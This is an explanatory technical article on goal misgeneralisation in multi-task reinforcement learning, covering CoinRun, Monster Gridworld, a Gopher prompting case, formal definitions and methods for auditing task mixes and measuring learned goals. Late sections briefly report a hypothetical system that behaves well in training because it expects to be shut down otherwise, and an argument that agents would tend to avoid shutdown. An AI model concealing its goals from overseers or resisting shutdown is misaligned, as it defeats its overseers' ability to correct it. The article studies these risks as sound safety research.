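# Training task composition and goal misgeneralisation in multi-task learning

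## What a task mix is and what it can leave undecided

Goal misgeneralisation is a machine learning failure in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training reward was correct. Whether it happens depends partly on the training mix, which is the set of tasks a system trains on and the share of training each receives. If two goals call for the same behaviour on every task in the mix, success in training is no evidence of which one the system has acquired. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, in simple video games. It took the term from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which found further cases in settings as different as grid worlds and a large language model.

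### Reinforcement learning on many tasks

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and the training algorithm adjusts that rule to raise the return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 fifty steps away counts for about 6. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the agent as more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that an agent that is standing still then never learns to walk to an object that would bring a reward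 later.

A task is a situation together with what earns reward in it. Multi-task training draws tasks from a probability distribution and looks for one policy with the highest expected return across them:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_c(s_t,a_t)\right]\right]$$

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its score, c is a task, and p, the training mix, is the distribution that tasks are drawn from. The outer 𝔼 is an average over tasks, and the inner 𝔼 is an average over the episodes that can occur when the agent follows π in task c. Within an episode, t is the step number, H is the last step, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r_c is the reward function of task c, and γ is the discount factor.

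Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, describe the usual multi-task objective, which gives each of k tasks the weight 1/k. Each task has its own reward and dynamics, and the policy receives a label for the current task. Corrado et al. object that an average can hide a failure, since an agent that earns 10 on each of nine easy tasks and nothing on a hard tenth still averages 9.

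Goal misgeneralisation is possible for a different reason, which is that J depends only on what the policy does in the tasks that p gives weight to. Two policies that act alike in all of those tasks have the same J, however differently they would act elsewhere, so further optimisation on the same mix will not separate them. Shah and colleagues say that which policy training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

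### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game with varied, program-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for touching a coin. Each level is a task, since it fixes both a situation and what earns reward there. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the coin was placed at a random reachable spot instead, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

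An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 tasks with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test tasks. A policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the agent did slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their recorded runs, the agent jumps up and down against the far wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that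 couldn't detect it would, so the coin may have influenced them, though evidently not much.

A tall wall stands at the end of a level, so seeking the wall would look the same as heading right. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, through the wall. "Move right" therefore fits its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

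The many training tasks varied in layout and hazards, and this variety made the agents competent. Langosco and colleagues note that with too little of it, reinforcement learning tends to memorise action sequences that don't work in other tasks. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a hundred thousand such tasks could distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end no better than ten could. Mixing in even 2% of tasks with randomly placed coins greatly reduces the failure.

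Armstrong and colleagues offer a compact formal definition. Let R be the intended goal, the one that the training reward measures, and let R′ be some other reward function. Write π^R for a policy that maximises R, and π^R′ for one that maximises R′. The agent's policy π misgeneralises if, for some R′,

$$\pi\approx\pi^{R'}\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in the training tasks, but }\ \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in the test tasks.}$$

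The agent always behaves like a maximiser of R′, but a maximiser of R would behave the same way only in training. Such an R′ is a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the term a little more loosely, for a goal that calls for similar behaviour in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones. The looser definition is more useful because real task mixes often contain a few tasks in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

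### Lost competence and faulty rewards

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it no longer does anything sensible. Suppose a policy has learned to walk through a small grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal square. If the goal square moves and the policy walks efficiently to its old position, the goal has misgeneralised. If the start moves and the policy gets stuck because it learned only one route, its competence has failed to generalise.

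Langosco and colleagues quantify this contrast by comparing two explanations of a path, one in which the agent was heading for some goal and one in which it followed a fixed routine with no goal. A policy counts as misgeneralising if its test reward is low and the goal-directed explanation makes its paths more probable than the routine does. On example paths from the grid, the probability that a goal-directed agent produced the path was 0.9999 for the policy that walked to the old goal square and 0.07 for the one that got stuck. The method needs a prior probability for every goal the agent might have and quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so it is mostly useful for making the definition precise.

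Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there. One of their cases shows why this distinction matters in practice. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, and during training a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did little harm to its score. When they swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent expertly followed it from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties, and scored far worse than a random policy.

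A faulty reward is a separate problem and needs a different fix. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a racing agent that learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap. Its designers had rewarded a means of doing well in the race, so the agent scored highly on its training reward. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on its training reward as soon as the coin moves. Rewriting that reward would not help, because it is already given only for getting the coin, so the set of training tasks has to change instead.

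This distinction is harder to make when nobody is sure what the training feedback favoured. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. If its training contained few harmful requests, "give an informative answer" was a proxy goal that the feedback rarely tested. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, and then the feedback itself was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

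### The wrong goal as another task

In 2023 work on describing tasks to agents in natural language, Starace argued that goal misgeneralisation is inherently multi-task. Every definition of it requires both a goal the designers wanted and a different goal that the system pursues instead. Someone could also set an agent to pursue that second goal, so it counts as a task too.

The argument leads to a definition. Let c₁ and c₂ be two tasks from a set C, and let M₁ and M₂ measure how far an agent achieves each of them, for instance as a success rate. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, for some such pair,

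$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_2]>\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_1]$$

where the subscript on 𝔼 says that the average is over episodes in which the policy has been set task c₁. In words, an agent set task 1 scores higher on task 2's measure than on task 1's. For CoinRun, task 1 is getting the coin and task 2 is reaching the end of the level.

The inequality is easy to apply, but it is meaningful only when the measures are comparable. In a game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. An agent that pursues only chests must still pick up at least one key for every chest it opens, so raw counts of keys and chests may make it look like a key collector. In a maze with twice as many keys as chests, however, this agent can open every chest with half the keys. Comparing the fraction of all keys collected with the fraction of all chests opened therefore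 distinguishes it from an agent that has learned to hoard keys.

The word "task" here also covers tasks that were never set. In CoinRun, no training task rewarded the agent for reaching the end of a level as such, so the rival task exists only in the sense that somebody could have set it. Starace's argument shows that the same vocabulary can describe the CoinRun agent and an agent with fifty different assignments. This is useful to anyone composing a mix, who can list rival and intended goals in the same terms. But the argument does not show that the two agents will fail for the same reasons or respond to the same remedies. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what kind of mix the evidence comes from.

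### Three kinds of mix

A single-reward mix varies the situation but keeps the reward fixed, so r_c in the objective above is the same function for every c. Examples are CoinRun and the maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where a mouse always earns its reward by reaching the cheese and the mix determines how often the cheese is away from its usual corner. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes where the goal was a yellow line in some runs and a white line in others. Among agents with the same goal, changing only the random seed could change which objects an agent preferred after training.

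Even episode length can alter a single-reward mix. Shah and colleagues trained agents to gather apples in a grid world with monsters, where shields give protection but no reward. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely meets a world without them. In 200-step episodes, this agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and gathered fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Most of the direct evidence on training mixes and goals comes from single-reward mixes, including nearly all of the evidence on how large a share of the mix must put the goals in conflict.

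In a sequential mix, the agent trains on one goal and then on another. The main study of this is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents for 3 million steps to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of those agents for another 3 million steps on a second object. This produced 108 agents, including the single-stage ones, and they tested each on 276 pairs of objects. The distribution p does not fully describe this kind of training because the order of the stages can also matter. Brown and Young found that when the two goals share a feature, reversing the order can significantly change what the agent ends up pursuing, even though the tasks and their shares stay the same. They also say that comparatively little is known about how such sequences shape behaviour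 in new situations.

A joint mix trains several rewards together. This is what most researchers mean by multi-task learning, and it is the kind of mix with the least direct evidence about goals. The field has mainly studied competence. Corrado and colleagues, for example, test their method on benchmarks of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, measuring how much return the agent earns on each and how fast, but not what it would pursue if the tasks changed. The most relevant study is a workshop paper by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*. They used a simple environment in which the designers could specify some goals to the agent as an input but not others, and found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no explicable pattern. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues is also close to a joint mix, since the rewarded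 order of visits was new in every episode.

The rest comes from other kinds of learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, without any reward. They took three policies trained on a large collection of robot datasets and told them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of those datasets. All three instead picked up a coke can, a task found only in another dataset. In a smaller test on a real robot, the demonstrations paired one camera viewpoint with one instruction and a second viewpoint with a second instruction. When the policy was given the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. The wrong goal here is literally another training task, and the mix had never required the policy to distinguish the instruction from the viewpoint.

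Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, suggest why joint training might carry a risk of its own. A network shared between tasks has to represent the features that each task needs, which makes features that matter for one task readily available to another for which they are irrelevant. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, with one task per digit and a correlation between the two labels that changed between training and test. Irrelevant features accounted for 0.261 of the network's sensitivity when it learned one task and 0.328 when it learned both. With joint training, accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.7% on the training data but fell from 87.4% to 84.6% on the held-out data. A digit classifier has no goal in the sense that a maze agent does, so this is evidence for the mechanism but only weak evidence about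 goals. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the CoinRun experiment on a large joint mix, varying which rewards train together and recording which goal the agent then pursues.

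## Finding the goals that the training tasks cannot tell apart

Designers can look for proxy goals before training starts. They list the goals an agent might learn, work out what an agent with each goal would do in each training task, and cross out every goal that would lose reward in at least one task. Training on this mix of tasks will not discourage any unintended goal that remains. In CoinRun, for example, "reach the right-hand end" stays on the list.

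### A worked example

An agent stands in the middle of a room, with one object to its left and another equally far to its right. The episode ends when it reaches either object, and it earns 1 if that object is red and 0 otherwise. The intended goal is "red". The designers suspect that the agent might instead learn to go to crosses of any colour ("cross") or to go left whatever is there ("left"). They have four tasks to choose from.

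| Task | On the left | On the right | Choice under "red" | Choice under "cross" | Choice under "left" | Rivals that lose reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | red cross | blue ring | left | left | left | none |
| T2 | red ring | blue cross | left | right | left | "cross" |
| T3 | blue ring | red cross | right | right | left | "left" |
| T4 | blue cross | red ring | right | left | left | "cross" and "left" |

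A rival stays on the list only if no task in the mix penalises it.

| Training mix | Goals still on the list |
|---|---|
| T1 | "red", "cross", "left" |
| T1 and T2 | "red", "left" |
| T1 and T3 | "red", "cross" |
| T1 and T4 | "red" |

T1 alone penalises neither rival goal. The other mixes each add one task to T1, but they leave different goals open, so the number of tasks in a mix is a poor guide to how much the mix rules out. Ruling out a goal also assumes that the agent encounters the penalising task often enough to learn from it, which may not hold when such tasks are very rare.

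T4 penalises both rivals by itself, but T1 is still useful because an agent trained only on T4 could also succeed by going to rings or by going right, and T1 penalises both of those. The rooms in T1 and T4 have the same shapes in the same places, with the colours swapped. An agent that ignores colour has to behave the same way in both, so it loses reward in at least one. The pair therefore penalises every rival that ignores colour, including rivals that nobody thought to list. T2 and T3 form another such pair. "Anything except blue" depends on colour, though, and none of the four tasks penalises it. To penalise it, the designers would need a room with, say, a red ring and a green cross.

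All four tasks share one reward, so this is a single-reward mix. In a joint mix, the designers follow the same procedure but check each rival goal against what the current task rewards.

### When a task counts as distinguishing

In the example, each of the three goals dictates a single choice. Goals often permit several, and then the designers need a rule for tasks in which only some of those choices lose reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who call a task a level, supply one. Let V^R(π; c) be the expected return of policy π in task c under the intended goal R, and let V^R′(π; c) be its return under a proxy goal R′. The task is non-distinguishing if

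$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;c)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;c)$$

Here arg max stands for the set of policies with the highest return, so the condition holds when every best policy for the proxy goal is also a best policy for the intended goal. The task is C-distinguishing, for a constant C of 0 or more, if at least one best policy for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal:

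$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;c)\;\not\subseteq\;\left\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;c)\ge \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';c)-C\right\}$$

C sets how large the loss must be for a task to count as distinguishing. When C = 0, every task belongs to one of the two classes, but a larger C leaves some tasks in neither. Suppose the intended goal rewards a red cross with 1 and a red ring with 0.9, while the proxy goal rewards only rings. In a room with one of each, an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses 0.1 of the intended reward. The room is C-distinguishing at C = 0.05 but belongs to neither class at C = 0.2.

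The two goals play different roles in these definitions because training gives only the intended reward. It can steer an agent away from the proxy goal only where pursuing that goal earns less intended reward. Whether pursuing the intended goal reduces proxy reward makes no difference. Take a room with a red cross and a red ring, where the intended goal is "red" and the proxy goal is "cross". An agent pursuing "cross" goes to the red cross and earns full reward, so the room is non-distinguishing, even though an agent pursuing "red" might well go to the ring. If "cross" is the intended goal and "red" the proxy, the same room is distinguishing, because an agent pursuing "red" may go to the ring and earn nothing.

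In the maze where a mouse looks for cheese, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. When the cheese is in the corner, the same shortest path reaches both goals, so the task is non-distinguishing. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets no reward. The best possible return is γ^(d−1) if the cheese is d steps away, so at γ = 0.99 and ten steps the mouse misses out on about 0.91. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no policy gets any reward, and the task is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is away from the corner. This can easily happen, because the program that generates the mazes puts a wall on each free square with a probability of 25% and does not check that a route exists. For convenience, Abdel Sadek and colleagues count all mazes with the cheese away from the corner as distinguishing, which slightly overstates the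 number that are.

The full name of their second class is "possibly" distinguishing, and another maze shows why the qualifier is needed. Suppose the cheese blocks the only route to the corner. The episode ends when the mouse takes the cheese, so the mouse can never reach the corner, and all policies are equally good under the proxy goal. Some of these policies avoid the cheese, so the task is distinguishing by the definition. Yet a mouse that heads for the corner will run into the cheese and earn full reward. For such tasks, it helps to ask what an agent with the proxy goal would probably do, as well as what the goal permits.

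### A symmetric definition of ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for a whole training environment instead of a single task. It calls the environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The two goals are interchangeable in this definition because it requires the sets to be equal, not just one to include the other.

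Ambiguity is a stricter condition, so auditing for it alone is less cautious. The room with the red cross and the red ring is not ambiguous between "red" and "cross", because going to the ring is optimal only for "red". A designer who checked only for ambiguity would pass the room as safe, even though training there gives an agent that prefers crosses no reason to stop.

Friedl and colleagues use their definition to prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralises if three conditions hold. The conditions are that the method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training, that the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and some other goal, and that in some new situation every optimal policy for the other goal does very badly by the intended one. To prove this, they consider an agent that is optimal for the other goal everywhere. Because the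 training environment is ambiguous, the agent's behaviour in training is also optimal for the intended goal, so the method may produce this agent, even though it does very badly by the intended goal in the new situation.

The proof uses only half of the definition, namely that policies optimal for the other goal are also optimal for the intended goal. This is Abdel Sadek and colleagues' condition, so the proof also covers mixes made up entirely of non-distinguishing tasks, whether or not they are ambiguous. It establishes only a possibility, because it assumes a training method with no bias towards particular goals, and real methods have such biases.

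### What happened when tasks were missing

The apple-gathering world that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld is a real example of an omission that an audit could have found. The 14 × 14 grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and −1 for touching a monster. If it is carrying a shield when it touches a monster, it gets no penalty, and the monster and the shield both disappear. It can carry up to ten shields. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent cannot rely on outrunning them.

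The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. A rival goal is to prefer shields at all times. Both goals lead to much the same behaviour while monsters are present, so the reward penalises the rival goal only when no monsters are left. The agents train25, train100 and train200 had the same grid and the same reward, but trained in episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps respectively. Shah and colleagues trained each kind of agent from ten random seeds for at least 3 billion steps, discarded the best and worst seeds, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps each. Once the monsters were gone, train100 and train200 picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. The train25 agent kept taking shields but, as Shah and colleagues describe, also turned partly to apples, so it learned something between the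 intended goal and always preferring shields.

An inventory of starting positions would not reveal this omission, because they were generated in the same way for all three agents. Monsters disappear because a competent agent destroys them, which takes more than 25 steps, so an audit has to include the situations that a trained agent will bring about. The train25 agent was rewarded for apples in training and never for shields, so it could in principle have worked out that shields had no value of their own, but it could do well in 25 steps without doing so.

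A second grid world in the same paper has a similar gap. Its agent learns continuously and never starts a fresh episode. It gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. With nine of the ten trees standing, a new one appears with a probability of about 0.29 per step. With one standing, the probability is about 0.09, and with none it is one in a million. Early on, the agent chopped too poorly to make trees scarce, so getting better at chopping served both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". When it improved, it cleared most of its worlds of trees, and only then did the two goals require different behaviour. It earned almost nothing for a long time, but eventually learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained. In versions where trees could not regrow from zero, the scarcity came too late for the agent to learn from it, and it never recovered.

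The third case involves a language model and no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression has exactly two unknowns, and the computer asks for their values before giving the answer. The examples in the prompt take the place of a training mix. They are consistent with at least three goals: to ask about whatever is unknown, to ask at least one question, or to ask exactly two. Shah and colleagues tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number.

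Gopher handled expressions with one unknown and with three, which rules out the possibility that it always asked two questions. But when there were no unknowns, it still produced a question. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer 8 only after the user replied. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe this as always querying the user at least once. The prompt's instructions mentioned expressions with "zero or more" unknown variables, but none of its ten examples had zero. An eleventh example with no unknowns would have been a distinguishing task.

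The examples had also left out cases with one unknown and cases with three, but those omissions did no harm. With one unknown, an agent that asks at least one question and an agent that asks about whatever is unknown can behave identically. A gap in the training mix matters when the remaining candidate goals call for different behaviour in the missing situation, so it is possible to rank gaps by importance instead of trying to fill them all.

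Filling a gap also may not require covering the full range of situations. When Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of the level, it learned to get coins anywhere in the level. All of this evidence comes from single-reward mixes or a prompt, and Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to fail. The cases show that a missing task can lead to the wrong goal, but they give little idea of how often this happens.

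### Goals that no list will contain

Designers don't always have to think of rivals one by one. If they can describe every possible goal with a few numbers, they can calculate which ones fit the training data. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that learns a user's taste in flights by giving weights to cost (c), number of stops (s) and flying at night (n), where a negative weight is a dislike. It sees the user make two choices. Both times she takes the only non-stop flight on offer, although it is at night. Simplified, the weights that explain both choices are those that satisfy

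$$s\le 3c,\qquad s\le n-c,\qquad s\le n+c$$

A strong enough dislike of stops satisfies all three conditions, whatever the user thinks of high prices and night flights. Her real weights for cost, stops and night are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2, which fit equally well, and books expensive flights at night. The inequalities also show which choices would have helped. If she had chosen between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices, she would have picked the cheaper one, which would have ruled out every positive weight on cost.

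Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its actions, gives some formal support for varying the situation in this way. Even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour may fail to identify the reward, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can identify it up to a constant. The proof applies to agents that also receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied, and it requires the agent to have the same reward in every environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is closer to the problem of composing a training mix, because it lets the observer choose which environments to watch the agent in. Both works concern an observer trying to identify the reward, whereas training can stop at any policy that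 earns it.

Without that requirement, no finite mix is enough. An agent with the goal "red, except in new places" goes to the red object in T1, T2, T3, T4 and any other room the designers add, because a room in the mix is no longer new. In general, for any finite mix there is a goal that matches the intended one in every task of the mix and differs from it everywhere else. If 20 states appear in no training task and a goal can assign each of them a reward of 0 or 1, then more than a million different goals give the same rewards in every state that training covers.

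How much these goals matter depends on how likely an agent is to learn one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar that treats all reward functions with optimal training performance as equally likely. They describe a new situation in which most of these functions do not favour letting the agent be shut down, and conclude that the agent would probably avoid shutdown. Equal likelihood is a strong assumption, because a goal such as "red, except in new places" requires the agent to recognise new places, and the training tasks do not reward that ability. Shah and colleagues expect that a learner's inductive biases will typically make one of the compatible goals much more likely than another.

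Still, not all conditional goals are contrived. In Monster Gridworld, the intended goal is conditional (collect shields only while there are monsters), and the proxy goal is simpler. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that has a goal its designers didn't intend, but expects them to shut it down if it misbehaves. It would act as intended throughout training, whatever the tasks were.

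Ordinary rival goals can be just as hard to foresee. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. They also imagine an assistant that arranged a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants rather than to meet her wishes. Few people listing rival goals in 2019 would have considered a pandemic. It may be easier to list the features that stay constant throughout the mix, such as the position of the coin or the number of unknowns, and ask which goals could depend on each. That list is also endless, but it shows where to look for rival goals.

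Sometimes designers know the rival goal and still can't penalise it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If all the training labels are right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, so the engineer can't label that code reliably. Adding it to training with the engineer's mistaken labels would penalise the intended goal but not the rival. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will learn to reproduce the evaluator's judgement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that designers can train on distinguishing tasks once they have found them, and that the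 reward on those tasks is reliable.

### What an audit is good for

An audit can show that a mix of tasks is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. Designers can find out that a rival goal earns full reward in every task before they pay for billions of training steps. They can also see which added task would help most, such as T4 in the example.

The goals left on the list are also useful after training. Shah and colleagues discuss systems that keep track of every solution consistent with the training data and refer a decision to a person when those solutions disagree. If the system acts only when all the solutions agree, it may refer too many decisions to be practical. Comparing only a short list of plausible rival goals would reduce the number of referrals, but the system would miss any rival that isn't on the list.

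The same list helps designers choose tests, and the best task to train on is not always the best one to test with. For an agent trained only on T1, T4 would be the most useful task to add to training because it penalises both rival goals. T4 is less informative as a test because an agent that seeks crosses and one that has learned to go left both go left. T2 and T3 together separate all three goals. An agent that seeks red goes left in T2 and right in T3, one that seeks crosses goes right in both, and one that has learned to go left goes left in both.

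## Measuring which goal the agent learned

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers test it on tasks where the rival goals require different behaviour. An agent that earns little reward on these tasks may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have got lost, failed to see an object, or bumped into one object while heading for another. Careful researchers therefore check that the agent is still competent, record its choices, correct for accidents, and repeat the procedure over several training runs. Nearly all the evidence comes from mazes and simple video games with single-reward or sequential mixes.

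### Building a fair test

Researchers can make the goals conflict by moving the rewarded object, as in CoinRun, or by running a preference test, which puts objects that satisfy different goals in one task and records which the agent reaches first. In an early version of this test, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually went to the gem, apparently choosing by colour rather than shape.

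While reproducing this result, Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the agent did not have an even choice between the line and the gem. The agent sees a shrunken picture of the maze, in which the line vanished about 50% of the time and the gem only about 20%. An agent that cannot see the line may go to the gem whatever its goal is. The two objects were also slightly different yellows, and in some mazes the agent could not reach one without passing over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, fixed the maze size at 5 × 5 and removed dead ends. The first agent they trained in the new mazes still preferred the yellow gem, so these flaws do not account for the original finding.

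### Checking competence

Abdel Sadek and colleagues start from the intended return on distinguishing tasks, which is low if the agent pursues the proxy goal. It is also low if the agent is simply lost, so they measure two more things. The intended return on non-distinguishing tasks shows whether training worked at all. The proxy return on distinguishing tasks is what the agent would have earned if the reward had been for the proxy goal. They never train on this reward and use it only for scoring. The three numbers together narrow down the explanation:

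| Intended return, non-distinguishing tasks | Intended return, distinguishing tasks | Proxy return, distinguishing tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | the agent learned the intended goal |
| high | low | high | the agent learned the proxy goal |
| high | low | low | its competence did not carry over, or it has a third goal |
| low | low | low | it never learned the task |

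Neither extra score is enough on its own to show goal misgeneralisation. An agent in the third row does well on non-distinguishing tasks but has not shown that it can pursue any goal when the goals conflict. A high proxy return shows that an agent can do this, but goal misgeneralisation also requires success on the kind of task that training rewarded. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, every agent scored well on non-distinguishing tasks, and proxy return was high where intended return was low, which matches the second row.

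A perfect agent would score below the maximum because a few of the test mazes have no route to the cheese. Scores are therefore best compared with the return of agents trained only on distinguishing tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it hard to write down a proxy reward for their version of the game with keys and chests, so they counted how many keys the agent carried on average. The distinguishing tasks had only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

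An average can also hide where an agent goes wrong. One agent from each training set-up was tested on 122 copies of the same maze, with the mouse starting in the same place and the cheese in a different square each time. Some agents had blind spots, which are cheese positions where they did badly despite doing well at others.

In preference tests, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by average episode length. This doesn't depend on which object the agent prefers, because an episode ends when the agent reaches either one. A trained agent takes about 4 steps and a random one about 96. The share of episodes in which the agent reaches an object would be less useful, because even a random agent usually reaches one before the limit of 500 steps. But very long episodes can distort the average. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and gets stuck in the other 40% averages about 200 steps,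 which looks worse than random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this rarely happened.

### Correcting for accidents

An agent on its way to one object may step on the other by chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by placing a yellow line and an invisible object in mazes with an agent that sought yellow lines. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat reaching an object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it.

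The same reasoning helps with weaker preferences. Suppose an agent heads for object A in a fraction q of episodes and for B in the rest, and that accidents are equally common in both directions. It will then reach A first in a fraction

$$p=0.8\,q+0.2\,(1-q)$$

of episodes. If it reaches A first 65% of the time, q is 0.75, so the raw figure understates how often it was heading for A. Accidents pull every recorded preference towards an even split.

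The 20% baseline is specific to small mazes without dead ends, so each environment needs its own. In CoinRun, where the agent has to run past most possible coin locations, the blind policy of Armstrong and colleagues got the coin in more than half of its tasks.

### From choices to scores

Brown and Young ran the largest preference test. Their objects came in four colours and six shapes, which makes 24 objects and 276 pairs. Half of the objects had a colour or a shape that no agent had trained to reach. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, in varied mazes. In each episode, the agent reached one object first, reached the other first, or reached neither within 200 steps.

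They summarised the results with Elo scores, a system best known from chess ratings. Each object gets a score V for each agent, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent chooses one object over the other:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To deal with the third outcome, Brown and Young treat "neither" as another competitor. They split each result into three two-way contests by leaving out one outcome at a time. Suppose an agent reaches A first in 75 episodes, B first in 15 and neither in 10:

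| Contest | Episodes | Share for the first | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75 to 15 | 83% | 280 |
| A against neither | 75 to 10 | 88% | 350 |
| B against neither | 15 to 10 | 60% | 70 |

The gap between A and B is 400 × log₁₀(75/15), or about 280 points. Brown and Young fix the score of "neither" at zero, so on this evidence alone A would score 350 and B 70. If another agent reached A 5 times, B once and neither 94 times, the gap would still be 280 points, but A would score about −510 and B about −790. Fixing the zero point therefore separates an agent that pursues both objects from one that rarely pursues either.

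Scores can always fit the results for a single pair exactly, but 24 scores may not fit the results for all 276 pairs, because Elo assumes that preferences are consistent. If an agent chooses A over B at odds of 5 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, it should choose A over C at 10 to 1. No set of scores can describe an agent that usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

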